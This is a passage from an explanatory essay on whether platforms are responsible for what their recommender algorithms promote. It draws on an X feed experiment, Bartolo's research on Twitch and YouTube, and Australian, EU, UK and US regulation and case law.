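Chance could easily explain all the differences in the right-hand column, but probably not those in the left. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt towards each party.

To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues compared the posts in the two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, though liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones in the algorithmic feed. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7 per cent of the chronological feed but only 11.3 per cent of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent.

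People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, while those who switched it off kept following the same accounts as before, so they still saw their posts. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which researchers only switched the algorithm off, found no effect on political attitudes.

Proponents of the demand defence treat the accounts a person follows as good evidence of what that person wants, as Chen and colleagues did with YouTube subscriptions. On X, however, random assignment to a feed changed whom people followed. Users still chose to follow activists themselves, but some would not have done so with the other feed. If YouTube's recommendations had a similar effect before 2019, they partly created some of the demand that Chen and colleagues observed in 2020. We cannot tell from their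 data whether this happened, and the result from X may not apply to YouTube.

The experiment has other limits. The left-hand column is based on about 1,200 people, who had chosen the chronological feed and may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. Most participants reported their own compliance, and the shift in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. The results also do not show that anyone at X intended a conservative tilt. Software designed to increase engagement could produce one unintentionally, and earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company.

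### How far demand and design can be separated

Researchers can isolate the effect of design by giving comparable users different systems, as Gauthier and colleagues did. Comparing platforms is a less precise test. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* reports that YouTube promoted more extreme material after contact with far-right content, while Reddit and Gab did not. The three sites host different material, so design may not explain all of the difference, but an interest in far-right content does not lead to the same recommendations on every platform.

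Nobody can divide a recommendation into, say, 60 per cent demand and 40 per cent design, because today's clicks depend partly on what the software showed people last year, and the software learned from the clicks before that. There is also no neutral feed to compare with. Arcamona and colleagues note that even a chronological feed can encourage people to post excessively, because the newest posts come first.

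X could choose between two feeds for the same users, and in 2023 one of them led more people to follow conservative activists than the other did. Those users' tastes help explain the effect, but by Bartolo's argument X still has to justify choosing that feed, however much those tastes contributed.

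## What the argument asks of platforms and regulators

A platform that accepts responsibility for its recommendations still has to work out what would make them responsible. Bartolo took up this problem in her PhD thesis, using Amazon's bookshop and Twitch as case studies. In 2023, shortly before she finished, the thesis was titled *Algorithmic recommendation as repair work*, and its subtitle included the phrase "a more just distribution of attention". The final title, as listed by ADM+S, ends with *Conceptualising and operationalising socially responsible algorithmic recommendation*. Operationalising a principle means making it something people can apply and measure. Published summaries of the thesis describe these aims but do not explain its framework in detail.

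The word "repair" implies that something is already broken. According to ADM+S, Bartolo paid particular attention to historically under-represented creators who want more visibility. Recommenders learn from past clicks, so a formula that starts treating everyone alike today can preserve those creators' disadvantage. This reading goes a little beyond the summaries, but it implies that a responsible platform has to correct for some of its past choices as well as avoid new mistakes.

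### Two kinds of fairness on Twitch

Bartolo told the ADM+S symposium in 2021 that Twitch seemed to define fairness as more homepage visibility for smaller streamers. She also wanted to know how socially diverse the homepage was. These aims can diverge. A hypothetical homepage could give all ten of its places to smaller streamers from the same social group.

| Change to the homepage | Places for small streamers | Places for women |
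|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Twitch adds the four most popular small streamers | 5 | 2 |
| Twitch adds the three most popular women | 1 | 5 |

Twitch can report a large gain in fairness by favouring small streamers, even if it recommends no more women than before. If it favours women instead, the extra recommendations may all go to women who are already well known.

Twitch would also need a benchmark. Suppose women make up a fifth of all streamers, so that two homepage places in ten would match their share. Bartolo described Twitch as part of a toxic and misogynistic gaming culture, and if hostility has kept women from streaming, matching their present share would preserve the effects of that hostility. But a higher target depends on a guess about how many women would otherwise have streamed. Earnings don't settle the question either. A data breach in October 2021 revealed Twitch's 100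 highest-earning streamers, and Jackson, in *The future of social gaming*, counts three solo women among them. The list shows a clear inequality, but not how much of it the homepage caused.

Twitch's voluntary identity tags make social diversity easier to study, though they are an imperfect measure. Twitch said its "LGBTQIA+" tag was for allies as well as members of the community, so a count of tagged streams may include streamers who are not LGBTQIA+. Tags can help harassers as well as sympathetic viewers find streamers, which gives some streamers good reason not to use them. Viewers can also search by tag, so Twitch could give streamers the tags they asked for without recommending any of those streamers more often.

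### Saying what diversity is for

The idea of "diversity with a mission", which Bartolo borrows from Natali Helberger, addresses this kind of confusion. Helberger starts from the sort of democracy people want and then asks what variety of news would serve it. A platform that states its aim before measuring anything can't pick whichever figure looks best afterwards.

Whether music has become more diverse in the streaming era depends on whether the aim is to spread income, broaden the range of countries or vary the sound. Patrik Wikström, who directed QUT's Digital Media Research Centre, told the symposium that about 57,000 of Spotify's 8 million artists, fewer than 1 per cent, generated 90 per cent of its revenue. Critics saw extreme concentration, but Spotify was proud of the figure because the number of artists had roughly quadrupled in six years. Wikström added that, according to decades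 of studies, people now listen to more artists from more countries, but the songs sound increasingly alike.

A company that states an aim may not pursue it, especially if doing so would lose it users and revenue. Jeffrey Chan, the computer scientist on the same panel, thought that either the business model or the regulation might have to change when profit and social aims conflict.

### Who decides on contested subjects?

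Bartolo said that YouTube and Amazon had been reluctant to get involved in disputes over subjects such as feminism, even though YouTube openly promoted chosen sources on the coronavirus. One of her search terms on Amazon was "critical race theory". She thought that cultural spaces that are supposed to be non-political quickly become political, and that platforms and researchers have to grapple with that.

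Bartolo is right that platforms cannot really stay out of these judgments, since a company that ranks writers on feminism by popularity has still chosen how to rank them. But the judgments are easier to make about health. Mark Sanderson, the search specialist, told the symposium that Google had stopped leaving medical searches to its algorithms alone and had begun identifying sources it trusted. It asked the people who rate its results whether they would give a treatment to their own child. Medical experts sometimes disagree, but they can appeal to trials, whereas no comparable evidence can settle which writers on feminism deserve the top place.

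Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, offers a partial answer in *Recommender systems and algorithms* (2022). It accepts that companies may rank by authority or diversity, but calls for consultation, public scrutiny and testing of how they decide which sources are authoritative. People would still disagree, but companies could no longer settle the matter in private. Companies could also start with modest criteria that do not require a verdict on feminism, such as whether a book in the women's history section is about women's history.

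Promotion and demotion can also hurt the people they are supposed to help. The eSafety Commissioner warns that software built to demote sexually explicit posts may also hide sexual health advice, and that such errors can disproportionately affect marginalised communities. A platform therefore has to check what its criteria do in practice.

### Watching outputs over time

For this checking, Bartolo drew on media scholar Taina Bucher, who argues for asking what algorithms do instead of what they are. Bartolo also cited Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann's idea of platform observability, which means holding platforms to account by watching their outputs over time as well as asking for their code.

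This approach avoids a common objection to transparency. Sanderson said search companies need some secrecy to fight spammers, and Chan agreed that anyone who knew the exact formulas could game a recommender more easily. A record of which videos YouTube recommended last month would reveal much less than the weights it used to choose them. It would also be more useful than the code to most of the public, who could see from it that feminist channels were missing.

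But researchers often depend on a company's goodwill to get such a record. A change to the API forced Bartolo and her colleagues to stop their YouTube audit after 47 days. Wikström's team spent four years building a relationship with a music platform before obtaining three years of data on about 150,000 users and 3.5 billion streams. A legal right of access would make this work less precarious.

Personalisation is a harder problem. The eSafety Commissioner's updated position paper, *Recommender Systems* (2026), notes that outsiders find it harder to identify patterns across users as feeds become more individual. Researchers can collect data from many real accounts, but they then have to protect the account holders' privacy. Because outputs alone do not reveal what caused a pattern, investigators will sometimes also need internal documents and experiments.

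### Bartolo and the eSafety Commissioner

Bartolo and two of her co-authors on the YouTube audit, Jean Burgess and Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández, gave expert input to the 2022 statement, according to QUT's *eSafety Commissioner releases position statement for recommender systems and algorithms*. The Commissioner thanks them and five other named experts. The wording and recommendations are the regulator's own, and the statement does not identify what Bartolo contributed.

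The eSafety Commissioner asked companies to assess the risks of their recommenders throughout a product's life and to repeat their audits, because the systems keep changing. It wanted them to disclose their design choices, their algorithms' objectives and the good and bad outcomes, rather than the code itself. It also suggested offering alternative feeds and having people review posts that are spreading unusually fast. These were recommendations, so ignoring them did not in itself break the law.

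The 2026 update discusses cumulative harm, which builds up through repetition even when each item might be harmless on its own, and cites a 2023 essay by Bartolo and Matamoros-Fernández, *Online Harm*. *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix* (Angus, Burgess and Third, 2026) gives the example of endless make-up videos for girls. A moderator who checks the videos one at a time will find nothing to remove. Only the recommender determines whether a girl sees two or two hundred of them in a week, and YouTube has tried to space such videos out on teenagers' accounts.

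Cumulative harm is also the best reply to Nathan Powell, an executive at the Australian marketing company Fabulate. In *Is the 'Albo-rithm' making bad recommendations?* (2026), he argues that governments should tackle misogynistic or violent content and leave recommendation alone, though he accepts that platforms are responsible for what they repeatedly amplify. His approach works for a video that is harmful by itself, but the make-up videos contain no harmful content to tackle.

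### Australia's new duty of care

The Australian government's Basic Online Safety Expectations for online services did not specifically mention recommender systems in 2022, but they now include an expectation about them. The eSafety Commissioner can make companies report on how they are meeting this expectation. Enforceable industry codes also require some services to offer tools that limit access to certain material, such as pornography. Companies can comply partly by designing recommenders that do not promote that material.

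On 25 November 2026 Parliament went further and passed the Digital Duty of Care bill, So (2026) reports in *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*. The bill requires online services to take measures to keep users safe and platforms to let users turn off algorithms. It also aims to let people sue over harm caused by a platform's design. Penalties can reach 5 per cent of global revenue, whereas the September draft capped them at A$109.2 million. For a company with revenue of A$100 billion, the maximum is now A$5 billion, about 46 times the draft's cap.

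Parliament also had to deal with the kind of subject Bartolo thought platforms avoided. The September draft, summarised in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), required services to protect under-18s from content promoting "hostile ideas about women and gender equality". According to So, the bill's definitions in this area were amended. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said the law was not about disagreeing with feminism but about protecting children from content that promotes hatred of women, violence and harassment. An elected parliament has a better claim than a company to set such limits. But these limits cover only children and serious hostility, so Amazon presumably still has to decide for itself how to recommend Ben Shapiro's books to adults.

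### Are user controls enough?

The government mainly promoted the draft as giving users a choice over their feeds. It would require platforms to notify users over 16 and let them choose whether their default feed included personalised recommendations or only the accounts they followed. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off unless a user asked for them.

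Defaults matter because few people change their settings. The eSafety Commissioner cites a survey by the UK regulator Ofcom in which only 26 per cent of users said they had used content controls. It also cites research in which people complained about algorithmic feeds but found chronological ones less engaging and often switched back.

Angus and colleagues object that a switch offers users only two options, both defined by the platform. They would prefer feeds that give people much more control by letting them nominate sources they value or adjust the aims of the ranking. They point to Bluesky, a social network where users can design and share feeds.

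Even excellent user controls would do little to answer Bartolo's objection about social costs. A parent can turn off recommendations and still live among people whose feeds have discouraged them from vaccinating. The eSafety Commissioner made a similar point in 2022, writing that user controls would do less to reduce societal harms than individual ones. Controls are worth having because they support users' autonomy, but offering them does not fulfil a company's responsibility to everyone else.

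### The EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Services Act combines user choice with duties on companies. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. The largest must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and manage systemic risks. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to apply for the largest platforms' internal data to study these risks.

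This is close to a policy of observability, although the results so far are uneven. The eSafety Commissioner reports that platforms define and collect the data in their transparency reports differently, which has made risk assessments and audits inconsistent. In Tech Policy Press' *moving toward more responsible recommendations*, Mozilla researchers want companies to publish what their recommenders optimise for, which signals they use and whether they promote particular kinds of content. The last disclosure would let outsiders check a policy such as YouTube's promotion of authoritative sources against what the site recommends.

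The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 leaves much of the detail to Ofcom's codes. Under the children's codes, in force since July 2025, riskier services should keep pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. They should also make some other harmful material, such as violent content, less prominent. When certain services test changes to their recommenders, Ofcom expects them to measure whether the changes would expose users to more illegal content. These measures directly address placement, but they cover illegal content and risks to children, and do little about whose lawful content adults see.

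*Beyond possessive agency* criticises online safety law in the EU and the UK for treating platforms as neutral tools and agency as something each person possesses. The criticism is fair for the feed switch, which assumes that a user's preferences exist independently of the feed. It applies less well to the duties to reduce risk, which make sense only if a platform's design affects what people do.

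### Editorial choice in American law

In the United States, describing recommendation as an editorial choice can help either a platform or the people suing it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else provided. In the *Gonzalez* case, families of people killed in Islamic State attacks argued that this protection did not cover YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. The Knight Institute's *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* explains that an appeals court had ruled that it did.

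The families' lawyers argued that recommending was not a traditional editorial function, so the law did not protect it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, signed a brief arguing that this test had no basis in the statute and that the recommendations qualified for protection anyway. CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley, objected in its *Brief of Center for Democracy and Technology and 6 Technologies* (2023) that a legal distinction based on the type of algorithm would discourage companies from inventing better ones. This is a good reason to regulate what recommenders do instead of how they work, which is also how Bartolo approaches them. The Supreme Court decided the case in May 2023 without ruling on Section 230.

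In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in expression protected by the First Amendment when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to display and how. It did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without any standards of the platform's own. A company that says it merely gives users what they want may therefore weaken its claim to free-speech protection.

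In August 2024, a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok*. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230, which covers information from others, did not block her mother's claims. It added that the answer might have been different if Nylah had found the video through search. The court's distinction is very close to Bartolo's distinction between hosting and recommending, though the court allowed the case to proceed without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

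Other courts have disagreed. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a different federal appeals court considered a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. It held that Section 230 protected Meta because arranging and sorting other people's posts is part of what publishers do. Later that year, a New York appeals court dismissed claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Its majority reasoned that even if recommendations were the platforms' own speech, the First Amendment would protect them.

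A successful free-speech defence would not refute Bartolo's moral argument, because a platform, like a newspaper choosing its front page, can have a constitutional right to make a choice and still be blamed for choosing badly. But the defence could prevent American legislators from acting on her argument, and it may even limit observability. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Independent audits like the one Bartolo and her colleagues ran do not depend on such a law, although a platform can make them difficult by restricting access to its data.
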